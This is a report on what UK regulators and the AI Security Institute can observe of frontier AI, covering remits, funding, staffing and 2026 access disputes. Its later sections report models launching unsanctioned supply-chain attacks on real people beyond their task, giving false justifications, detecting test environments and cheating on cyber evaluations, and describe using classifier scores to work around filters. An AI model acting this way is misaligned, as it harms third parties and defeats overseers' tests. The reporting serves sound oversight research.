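# What UK regulators can see of frontier AI systems, and the case for monitoring tools of their own

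## UK regulators and the ways of observing an AI system

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies, most of them American, build these models, and the same model may answer a patient's question, sift job applications and write software. The United Kingdom has no general AI regulator. Existing regulators each police the uses of AI in their own field, so the financial regulators are responsible for a bank's chatbot and the medicines regulator for a diagnostic tool. A government research body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the most capable models by agreement with their developers. Before any of these bodies can act on a harmful system, it has to be able to find out what the system is doing.

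### Regulation at the point of use

The Conservative government proposed this division of labour in a white paper of March 2023, and Labour kept it, though the emphasis changed. The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* contrasts the white paper, which expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, with Labour's later AI Opportunities Action Plan, which encourages them to promote innovation. Ministers describe the approach as regulation "at the point of use", meaning that the law applies to what somebody does with an AI system, such as lending, hiring or diagnosing, and not to building the underlying model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), applied the principle to "the vast majority of AI systems" in *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, a written answer to Parliament in April.

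At least 13 UK regulators have remits that involve AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Seven of them matter most for frontier models.

| Regulator | What it watches | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition, and how firms treat consumers | Deals between AI developers and large technology firms; misleading selling |
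| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | The conduct of financial firms | Firms' use of AI, under the FCA's existing rules |
| Bank of England | The soundness of banks and insurers, and the stability of the financial system | AI failures or AI-aided attacks that could spread between firms |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | The handling of personal data, in every sector | Personal data at any stage, from model training to a phone app |
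| Ofcom | Communications, including online safety | AI on services that the Online Safety Act 2023 covers |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Discrimination and human rights | Discriminatory results from AI in services and employment |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medicines and medical devices | AI with a medical purpose |

The CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom also share knowledge and run joint projects through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary body with no powers of its own over companies.

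Three of the seven explained the limits of their remits to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that its powers over AI apply "at the deployment and use-case level", and only within the sectors that Parliament has assigned to it. Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether any of the three could give or refuse prior approval for a new AI product. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said that it could not. William Malcolm of the ICO said that organisations must consult it about high-risk processing of personal data, but that it has no veto. The transcript contains no reply from Breeze, though Computer Weekly reported that Ofcom also lacks the power.

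Malcolm told the committee that the ICO's remit starts at model training, wherever the training involves personal data. Computer Weekly therefore slightly oversimplifies when it also describes all three regulators as confined to uses and deployment. The MHRA is a different exception. Bird & Bird explain that AI with a medical purpose very likely counts as a medical device and has to meet the device regulations before it goes on the UK market. But a general assistant does not obviously have a medical purpose just because many people ask it about their symptoms.

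This arrangement does not fit general-purpose systems neatly. Breeze spoke of "edge cases", including chatbots and image generators that do not fall squarely under the Online Safety Act, and Malcolm accepted that there were open questions about the models themselves. A minister has since told an MP, in an exchange carried by Westminster Brief, that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers power to bring unregulated chatbots into scope. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights report that followed in September, describes an overall system of many regulators, each responsible for some AI harms, with no single body to co-ordinate them.

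### The AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It examines models before their public release but neither approves nor bans them, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* points out. It is not a regulator and has no statutory powers. According to Narayan, its job is to build evidence about risks, inform government decisions and help make AI more secure.

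Members of Parliament have asked what would happen if that evidence were alarming. In July 2025 one asked whether the institute would receive statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, restated the case for regulating AI at the point of use and did not promise any such powers. In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if AISI judged that it could seriously help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Weapons of Mass Destruction*, cited the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and legislation against chemical and biological incidents. Neither stops a company from releasing a model, and he named no power that would.

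In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Responsibility for AISI went to the Cabinet Office and online safety policy to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office's new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside an AI Taskforce responsible for growth and public service reform, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The move brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister but did not make it a regulator. On 30 November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation, as 10 Downing Street reported in *We need to draw a line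 in the sand*.

Some of what AISI learns does reach regulators. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom's contact with the institute was very helpful because Ofcom has no powers "into that upstream layer", meaning the models underlying the services it regulates. But contact between officials is not a procedure for turning a worrying test result into an enforcement case. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, as considering AISI "disconnected from regulatory action".

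### Four things an overseer can observe

A system's outputs are the easiest thing for a regulator to observe. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot the same question in fifty wordings and keep the answers, so a regulator needs no special arrangement with the developer. This shows whether the system will do a given thing when asked. An evaluation, which is a structured test with a fixed set of tasks, can also measure how often it does so. Stephenson cited a Home Office report of November 2025 on the facial recognition algorithm used with the police national database, in which false matches reached 9.9% for black women. Testers see only their own conversations with a system, so they cannot tell how many members of the public run into the same failure, or in what circumstances. The developer may also change the model a week later, after which the results no longer describe the product in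 use.

A regulator can also read a developer's documents, which can show what the company knew, what it tested for and who was responsible. UK data protection law requires firms to write an impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data, and the Online Safety Act requires risk assessments from the services it covers. Malcolm thought that the two together would give regulators "a coherent picture", which seems optimistic, since the company chooses most of what goes in. According to Bird & Bird, the ICO's voluntary audits of AI recruitment tools showed that several providers had wrongly classed themselves as "processors", who merely act on a client's instructions, when they were "controllers", who decide how and why to use personal data and have heavier duties. A regulator that had read only the contracts could easily have accepted the wrong classification.

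Usage and incident data show what happens once people rely on a system. Usage data are raw or aggregated records of what people and software do with the system. An incident report notifies a public body that the system caused harm or nearly did. Stephenson's evidence described how HM Revenue and Customs had used AI to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, they had not permanently left. Some had come home across the Irish land border, and others had never boarded their flight. Each flag would have looked plausible on its own, and the fault was found only when somebody compared the flags with the facts. Such data still leave out harms that nobody notices or reports, and a count of failures does not explain why they happened. Regulators also do not receive the data automatically. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the Commons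 Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of several gaps.

An overseer can also examine the model itself, including its numerical weights and the calculations it performs as it answers, along with the data used to train it. This allows the overseer to look for causes, such as whether a bias comes from the training data, whether a safeguard blocks a dangerous ability or the model never had it, and whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The ICO expects to get closer to this with new powers under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to require technical reports from third parties at the provider's expense, which Malcolm said would let it "look under the hood". The science is immature, though, and an inspector who has the weights cannot simply read the model's reasons from them. The weights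 also don't show who uses the finished product and for what, or how it behaves once the company has added instructions, filters and search tools.

Specialists classify outside testing by how much access the tester has. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's outputs. (This is different from the common complaint that AI is a "black box", which means that its results are hard to explain.) Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, or the developer's hidden instructions to the model. White-box access lets the tester inspect, run and alter the model itself. Deeper access does not replace the other kinds of observation, because a laboratory could hold a full copy of a model and still not know that pensioners were losing money on its advice.

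The conditions of a test matter as much as its depth. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes a set of AISI tests in which the institute gave models internet access and switched off the filters that developers use against cyber misuse. This is a sensible way to measure the most a model can do, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer will encounter, which is mostly what a regulator of AI uses wants to know.

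### Power, money, skill and access

An overseer may be unable to see something for any of four reasons, each with a different remedy. It may lack the legal power to demand the information, the money to pursue it, staff with the skill to interpret it, or access to the model or data in a form it can use. A fair way to identify the obstacle is to ask which single change would let the overseer see what it is missing.

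The EHRC is limited mostly by money. It has strong powers to gather evidence, including the data behind a system that seems to discriminate, and Stephenson told the committee that its difficulty was "less about powers" than about capacity. Ofcom employs AI specialists and says it has the resources to keep up, but its legal powers do not extend to the underlying models. AISI has the skill and usually the access, but it cannot require developers to provide documents or models. It depends on the developers' goodwill, and sometimes on another government's. In September 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

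Legal power and access are the two that people most often confuse. A regulator can serve an information notice, which is a legally binding demand for documents, data or answers, and receive extensive paperwork but no working model. A small company abroad with no stake in the British market may send nothing in response. Breeze described such firms as a more acute enforcement problem than the technology giants. Conversely, some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so any regulator with the computers and staff to use them can have white-box access without a notice or an agreement.

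### An example: bad advice from a chatbot

Suppose a 58-year-old woman asks a chatbot what to do with her pension, follows its advice to put it all into one high-risk investment, and loses most of the money.

If the chatbot belongs to her bank, the route is fairly clear. The FCA's rules cover the bank's conduct whether a person or a machine gave the advice, and the bank remains accountable even if it bought the system from another company. She can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and regulated firms. Once an incident has led to an inquiry, the FCA can require the bank to hand over usage data (the conversation and similar ones with other customers) and documents (records of the tests it ran before launch).

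Now suppose she asked a general-purpose assistant whose developer has no FCA authorisation. A business that advises people on particular investments generally needs that authorisation, but it is not obvious whether the law would treat an assistant's reply as such advice from its developer. FCA staff can ask the assistant pension questions themselves and may well find that it sometimes answers badly, but they would learn nothing about her case. She may never complain to anyone because, as far as she can tell, the problem was the investment.

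The other regulators would each see at most a small part of the case. The ICO could ask for the developer's impact assessment and learn what the assistant did with her personal details, but poor advice is not in itself a data protection matter. The CMA would be interested in advertisements that called the assistant a dependable guide to money, and those are public. Ofcom's online safety duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children, so they don't cover lawful but foolish advice to an adult. The EHRC would need signs that, say, women were getting worse advice than men, which requires comparing many users. The Bank of England is concerned with financial stability, which one lost pension does not threaten, though ten thousand savers acting on the same answer in the same week might. The MHRA would have no role. AISI may have tested the underlying model, most likely for other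 dangers, but could not order a correction.

The developer's conversation logs could show how many other people received the same advice and give some clues to how many acted on it. The FCA could demand such records from the bank. To get them from the developer, it would first need either the developer's cooperation or grounds to investigate it for giving financial advice without authorisation, and it would already have to suspect a problem to start looking.

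## Staff, money and technical skills at the regulators

If the developer of that general-purpose assistant handed over its logs, FCA staff would have to analyse them. That could mean searching millions of conversations for pension advice, deciding which advice was bad, and checking whether the developer had left anything out. It is hard to find out how many regulators employ people who can do this. Most of the evidence is what regulators have told researchers and MPs about themselves.

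### What regulators reported in 2022

*Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest survey of the problem, but it is now old and came out a few months before ChatGPT. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI, produced it for the government's Office for AI.

The researchers wanted to build a survey to track how ready every UK regulator was for AI. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, which summarised the full study, they found that there was no single list of UK regulators and had to compile their own. It included the Bank of England, the CMA and bodies as specialised as the Farriers Registration Council, which oversees people who shoe horses. They then piloted the survey and interviewed staff in depth at large, medium and small regulators. A working group of regulators convened by the ICO commented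 throughout.

The findings are therefore regulators' opinions of themselves, not a count of specialists or a test of what they could do. People asked whether their organisation needs more support have an obvious reason to say yes. But the interviewees were admitting to weaknesses, and their answers were similar whatever the size of the regulator.

Interviewees described gaps in the regulatory system as a whole, within each organisation and among individual staff. They mentioned the organisational gap most often. Aitken and colleagues say these organisations lacked "absorptive capacity", the ability to take in new knowledge about AI, share it internally and change working practices in response. A regulator can hire a skilled data scientist and still lack this capacity if her findings never reach the lawyers who decide which cases to bring. Interviewees mostly blamed weak senior leadership.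 They also had trouble recruiting and keeping specialists, and one interviewee complained that regulators were "talking about the same thing but in different ways".

The study covers both regulating other people's AI and using AI in the regulator's own work, for example to sort documents or pick out firms to inspect. Interviewees reported gaps in both, and the Alan Turing Institute argued that any plan should cover the two together. But funding for regulators' own use of AI does not automatically help them regulate other people's, which matters when judging what the government has since paid for.

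### The proposal for a common hub

The study's main recommendation was an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub. The hub would have trained regulators' staff, mapped risks, looked for gaps in regulation, and helped regulators share people and equipment. It would also have developed prototypes and built shared AI tools, so that small regulators could use tools they couldn't have afforded to build themselves.

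The interviewees unanimously opposed a single AI regulator for the whole economy, and they thought that a unit inside central government might threaten their independence. Existing forums covered too few regulators and had no secure funding. They preferred a shared body run by an independent research organisation, with voluntary membership. The study recommended a politically independent centre of excellence in AI. The Turing Institute, which produced the study, fits that description rather well and so had some interest in the recommendation. France already has a comparable national centre, PEReN, which lends data science skills to the bodies regulating digital platforms.

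The hub does not appear to have opened. In early 2024 the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to the consultation on the white paper, announced a central team to assess and monitor AI risks across sectors. This put some of the hub's intended work inside government, where the interviewees had not wanted it. The same document launched the DRCF's similarly named AI and Digital Hub, which had a different purpose. Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI Digital Hub pilot report* (2025) describes it as a trial service that gave innovators free, informal advice on questions involving several regulators.

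The DRCF has only four members, all of them large. Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that four was "about right", partly because a bigger group is harder to co-ordinate. But this leaves the EHRC and the smaller regulators, which have the most to gain from shared tools, to take part through one-off projects.

### Confidence in 2023 and evidence in 2026

In autumn 2023, days before the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, Ofcom, the ICO, the FCA and the CMA gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Computer Weekly reported it under the headline *UK regulators confident they are ready for AI safety governance*. The table compares their statements with the evidence that the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard in February 2026. It includes the AI minister's remarks about AISI, taken from the Joint Committee's *Human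 Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Body | AI, data science and engineering staff | Autumn 2023, from Computer Weekly | February 2026, from the Joint Committee on Human Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Autumn 2023: about 50 AI experts, including data scientists, among some 1,350 staff. 4 February 2026: around 60 "AI and machine learning experts" | "Yes, we feel equipped"; resources "broadly adequate" for its existing remit | Has the resources to keep up, though the pace of change is the biggest challenge |
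| ICO | | "Well placed"; no gap in the law | Has the powers it needs; works "within the envelope we have" |
| FCA | | "Quite confident" in its existing tools | |
| CMA | | "Very confident" that a digital markets bill gave it enough flexibility | |
| EHRC | | | Budget of £17.1m; capacity is a bigger problem than powers |
| AISI | | | The minister credits it with "some of the world's most exceptional talent" |

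A blank means that neither Computer Weekly's account of the first hearing nor the transcript of 4 February contains the figure or statement. The body may well have published it elsewhere. The two Ofcom figures are not strictly comparable, because its witnesses described the groups slightly differently. Breeze also mentioned around 100 "tech experts", but did not say whether they included the 60.

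The contrast between the two years is smaller than it looks. In 2023 the regulators were mostly answering whether their existing legal powers could cover AI, and the ICO would still say yes. It told the Joint Committee that the challenges were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Ofcom was confident in 2023, but its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, warned that a flat cash limit from the Treasury would eventually cause "real constraints" and that any additional work on AI would need additional money. The EHRC, which was not one of the four, said in a published update on regulating AI that it lacked the resources to do the job as it would wish, Local Government Lawyer reported.

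Ofcom's specialist staff have grown by perhaps a fifth since 2023. Narayan, the AI minister, told the committee that Ofcom's hiring of machine learning engineers had "very significantly increased". That may be true of one type of engineer or of a different period, but the two headcounts do not show a dramatic increase. Breeze estimated that Ofcom regulates around 150,000 online services, which is 2,500 for each AI expert. Most of those services will never need an AI expert's attention, and Ofcom is much better resourced than the EHRC.

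Stephenson, the EHRC's chair, said that its budget had stayed at £17.1m since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions. It expected a small cost-of-living increase in the next financial year. She described the freeze as a 35% cut over ten years. This figure is rough, because she did not name a measure of inflation and the freeze has lasted nearer fourteen years than ten. If it is right, the EHRC would now need about £26m to buy what £17.1m once bought. During the freeze it has also taken on more work, including gender pay gap reporting.

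Stephenson gave two examples that show what things cost at that scale. The EHRC supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on for work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. His only route to redress was a court case that he could not have paid for himself. When the EHRC received more than 50,000 responses to a consultation, it used AI to group them by theme for staff to review. Doing this by hand, she said, would have taken several years or several hundred thousand pounds. An organisation that has to weigh a cost of that size carefully is unlikely to set up a laboratory for testing frontier models.

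Neither Breeze nor Stephenson discussed salaries, but flat budgets make recruitment harder. A regulator with a fixed budget can offer an engineer more only by spending less on something else, while developers with far more money are trying to hire the same people.

### What the specialists would need to be able to do

Headcount is a poor guide to whether a regulator could examine a frontier model. An "AI expert" at Ofcom might specialise in age checks or video recommendation algorithms. The hearings did not go into this detail, but at least four skills would matter.

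Designing an evaluation requires some statistics. Suppose FCA staff put 100 pension questions to an assistant and get no dangerous answers. Even if the questions are a fair sample of what customers ask, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million such conversations would produce 30,000 dangerous answers. The staff also have to decide beforehand what counts as dangerous, and write questions the way a worried 58-year-old would type them.

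Logs are also easy to misinterpret. Nobody can read a million conversations, so an analyst uses a classifier, a program that flags the suspicious ones. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains harmful advice, and the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 1,000. An analyst who treated every flag as correct would accuse the developer of giving harmful advice about eleven times as often as it did.

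Some tests also need a secure environment. Testers who give a system a web browser or let it run code have to use computers from which it cannot reach anyone else's. They have to guard unreleased models against theft. They also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass.

Regulators also need technical skills to judge developers' claims. A company might report that its new filter blocks 95% of harmful requests. A competent reader would ask who wrote the requests, whether the company had trained the filter on similar ones, how it performs in Welsh or Urdu, and how many harmless requests it also blocks. The ICO's coming power to order technical reports at the provider's expense will save it money and let it use outside expertise, but its staff will still have to set the questions and recognise a weak answer.

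### What the government has paid for since 2024

In February 2024 the Conservative government promised £10m to improve regulators' expertise in AI (PublicTechnology, *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise*, 2024). This was part of a £100m package, nearly £90m of which was for nine research hubs. PoliticsHome described the package as existing funding. Split equally among the 13 or more regulators with an interest in AI, £10m would give each less than £800,000. It is unclear how the money was divided, or how much of it paid for people who could test a model.

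Before the 2024 election, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the funding "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge" and asked the next government to agree a larger sum with the regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Its chair, Greg Clark, worried about how little regulators had compared with the major developers.

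Labour's first sum for regulators' capability was smaller, at £2.7m. The government announced it in September 2025 along with an £11m fund for AI assurance, according to MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025). Greenberg wrote in *UK Offers £2.7M to Regulators for AI Training and Adoption* that the £2.7m was to help regulators such as Ofgem, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office for Nuclear Regulation pilot AI systems, partly to speed up approvals. The DRCF (2025) received £800,000 from the government's AI Capability Fund, apparently part of the £2.7m, for a digital library to help innovators find the rules that apply to them.

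On the published descriptions, little of the 2025 money was for examining other people's AI. Processing applications faster does not help a nuclear regulator understand what a frontier model does, and a library of rules mainly helps companies. The projects may still be good ones, and staff who use AI at work probably do become better at spotting its faults, which was one of the Turing study's arguments for treating the two tasks together.

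In its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government also promised to discuss regulators' future capacity needs with them before the spending review. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "we have not had that conversation". Three weeks later, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked Narayan about an analysis of gaps in AI regulation, which MPs had first requested in 2023. He replied that he had not seen a single analysis covering AI as a whole, and that departments dealt with gaps as they found them, as his own had done with chatbots and online safety. Asked whether existing routes to redress could cope with large-scale AI harms, he cited the capability fund and Ofcom's recruitment, but called capacity "an ongoing area of concern". In April Narayan repeated the commitment to boost regulators' capabilities, without naming a sum.

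In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a statutory AI oversight body to monitor harms and sanction providers, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. It would compete with the existing regulators for the same specialists unless the government paid for more of them. The deadline for ministers to respond has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

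## The AI Security Institute's access to models in 2026

AISI already employs specialists whom most regulators would struggle to recruit, and it can afford them. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, puts AISI's budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives about $10m a year. That would be about $80m, several times the EHRC's entire budget. But AISI still depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. This hardly mattered for most of 2026, because the leading companies supplied their models voluntarily, but their cooperation became less certain in September.

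### How AISI's testing works

AISI grew out of a Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). All three companies have since worked with AISI to test their most advanced models. Google DeepMind signed a further research agreement in December 2025, and Microsoft began a partnership in May 2026 that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's blog. All these agreements are voluntary.

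The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, sets out what testers need from a developer, including the version of the model that customers will get and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training to refuse dangerous requests. If the customer version refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, a tester cannot tell whether the model is capable of it. Testers can use the helpful-only version to find out, and the customer version to check how well the safeguards hold. The institute also wants to switch filters on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrow task, as a well-funded attacker might.

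OpenAI and Anthropic have supplied at least some of this. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute credited both with in-depth access that included non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company shared the scores from its classifiers, the programs that judge whether a conversation looks dangerous. A tester with the scores might see that rewording a request had cut the suspicion score from 0.9 to 0.6, and continue in that direction, whereas without them she would learn only that the attempt had failed. By July 2026 AISI was also attacking the internal monitoring systems of frontier companies to find weaknesses. This is generous grey-box access, but AISI's 2024 list does not include a copy of the weights.

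AISI tests models before and after release. In 2024 it was piloting three tiers of testing, with a worrying result at one tier leading to the next.

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run automated questions and tasks in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| 2 | Tailor their methods to the model, devise new attacks on its safeguards and bring in some outside experts | One to two weeks |
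| 3 | Have experts probe the model at length, and sometimes compare how people perform with and without its help | Several weeks |

AISI called the tiers a work in progress and may have changed them since. They still show how easily a developer can limit a test without refusing it. A company that hands over a model ten days before launch leaves AISI time for the first tier and not much else. AISI saves time by designing its tests and outlining its report before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, though it would then have to show that the two are similar enough.

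The developer receives the results and can fix what the testers found. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also lists national security partners and international counterparts as recipients. AISI restricts the details even among its own staff, who work from named lists and use code names for each company and each pre-release exercise.

AISI has published findings on several named models, while its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The government's factsheet does not explain who decides what to publish or whether a developer can object.

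AISI does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science too immature. OpenAI and Anthropic both submitted models to AISI but objected that its methods differ from those of its American counterpart, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute*.

### What the tests found in 2026

In April AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. One test simulated a break-in to a corporate network, which required 32 steps in sequence, from reconnaissance to full control. Over ten attempts the model completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack three times, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Because the sample is small, three successes are compatible with a true success rate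 of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. Even the lower rate would worry a company, but AISI had given the model explicit instructions and access to the system, and could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

Few other governments could have run this test. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials at eight national cyber agencies in Europe, and only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos. The German agency had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it.

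Since the April test, which measured what a model could do when told to attack, AISI has studied what models do without being told. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that the real target relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the task. AISI was testing a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. It published the figures more than three weeks after Astra's release, so the early testing did not warn the public in advance.

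AISI studied this behaviour because it had already seen a real case. In July its staff discovered that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. One of the models was Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had attempted a supply-chain attack on people with no connection to the test. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the test as a simulation, ran the model in it again, read its written reasoning and questioned it about who its targets were (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

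Mythos 5's reasoning often included the claim that the targets were part of the simulation, but the justifications did not hold up. A genuine mistake about the set-up could explain this, but the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a test. Their results also suggest that regulators should be wary of monitoring AI systems by reading the reasons the systems give for their actions.

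Two other AISI findings affect how far its numbers can be trusted. In April it reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out which organisation it was in, despite countermeasures. In July it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may therefore score highly by taking a shortcut, or behave well because it recognises the test. AISI can check for both by reading the full record of what an agent did, but this requires access to the record and a lot of staff time.

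### Mythos 5.1 and the American review

The US government had shown in June that it could cut off foreign access to a model. On 12 June it barred everyone except US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to them. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In a Lords debate on 16 June carried by Westminster Brief, a minister said AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release.

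Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a Financial Times report. Unnamed British officials cited by the Financial Times saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic's announcement described the model as available only to a set of US organisations. It added that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of a later Politico story.

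On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked another company. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked how confident the government was in developers' own pre-release tests and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Three days later Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he complained that his committee had asked in July to meet AISI and had waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when MPs would be away.

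De Zoete also wrote to Byrne that month, confirming that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, no other foreign organisation had received it either, so the company had not singled out the UK. De Zoete added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, as the Cabinet Office had separately told ITPro, so AISI had not lost access to every American model.

He argued that AISI could still "test a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. If several companies reach a similar level at about the same time, testing one of their models gives a fair idea of what the others can do, but is a much weaker guide to how they behave. For example, the invalid justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues found were particularly common in Mythos 5, and tests of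 Astra would not show whether Anthropic had fixed them in Mythos 5.1.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. It cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly made the request, aiming to secure US systems before partners received the models. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

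Anonymous sources in both governments make it quite likely that the request was made, but they do not establish its terms. The US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's early access to Astra fits that policy only if American testers had finished with the model first, or if somebody made an exception. It is also unclear whether the request was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and which other models it affected. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI had launched on 22 September, but neither company had confirmed the link when the article appeared.

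According to Politico, the White House wanted a delay, not a permanent ban. For pre-release testing the difference may be small, because if the American review ends on launch day, AISI gets the model at the same time as everyone else.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He described weeks of work with the US government and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. This was the closest any minister came to acknowledging the problem, and The Indian Express noted that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan also said that a country reliant on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

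The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but Gemini is a Google product, and neither newspaper reported Narayan naming a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) reports that Google announced the model on 30 September, initially with restricted access. The testing under way on 12 October therefore came before general release, but some customers may already have had access. The testing shows that AISI had early access to at least one leading model, but not whether it ever received Mythos 5.1.

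### What AISI could observe without early access

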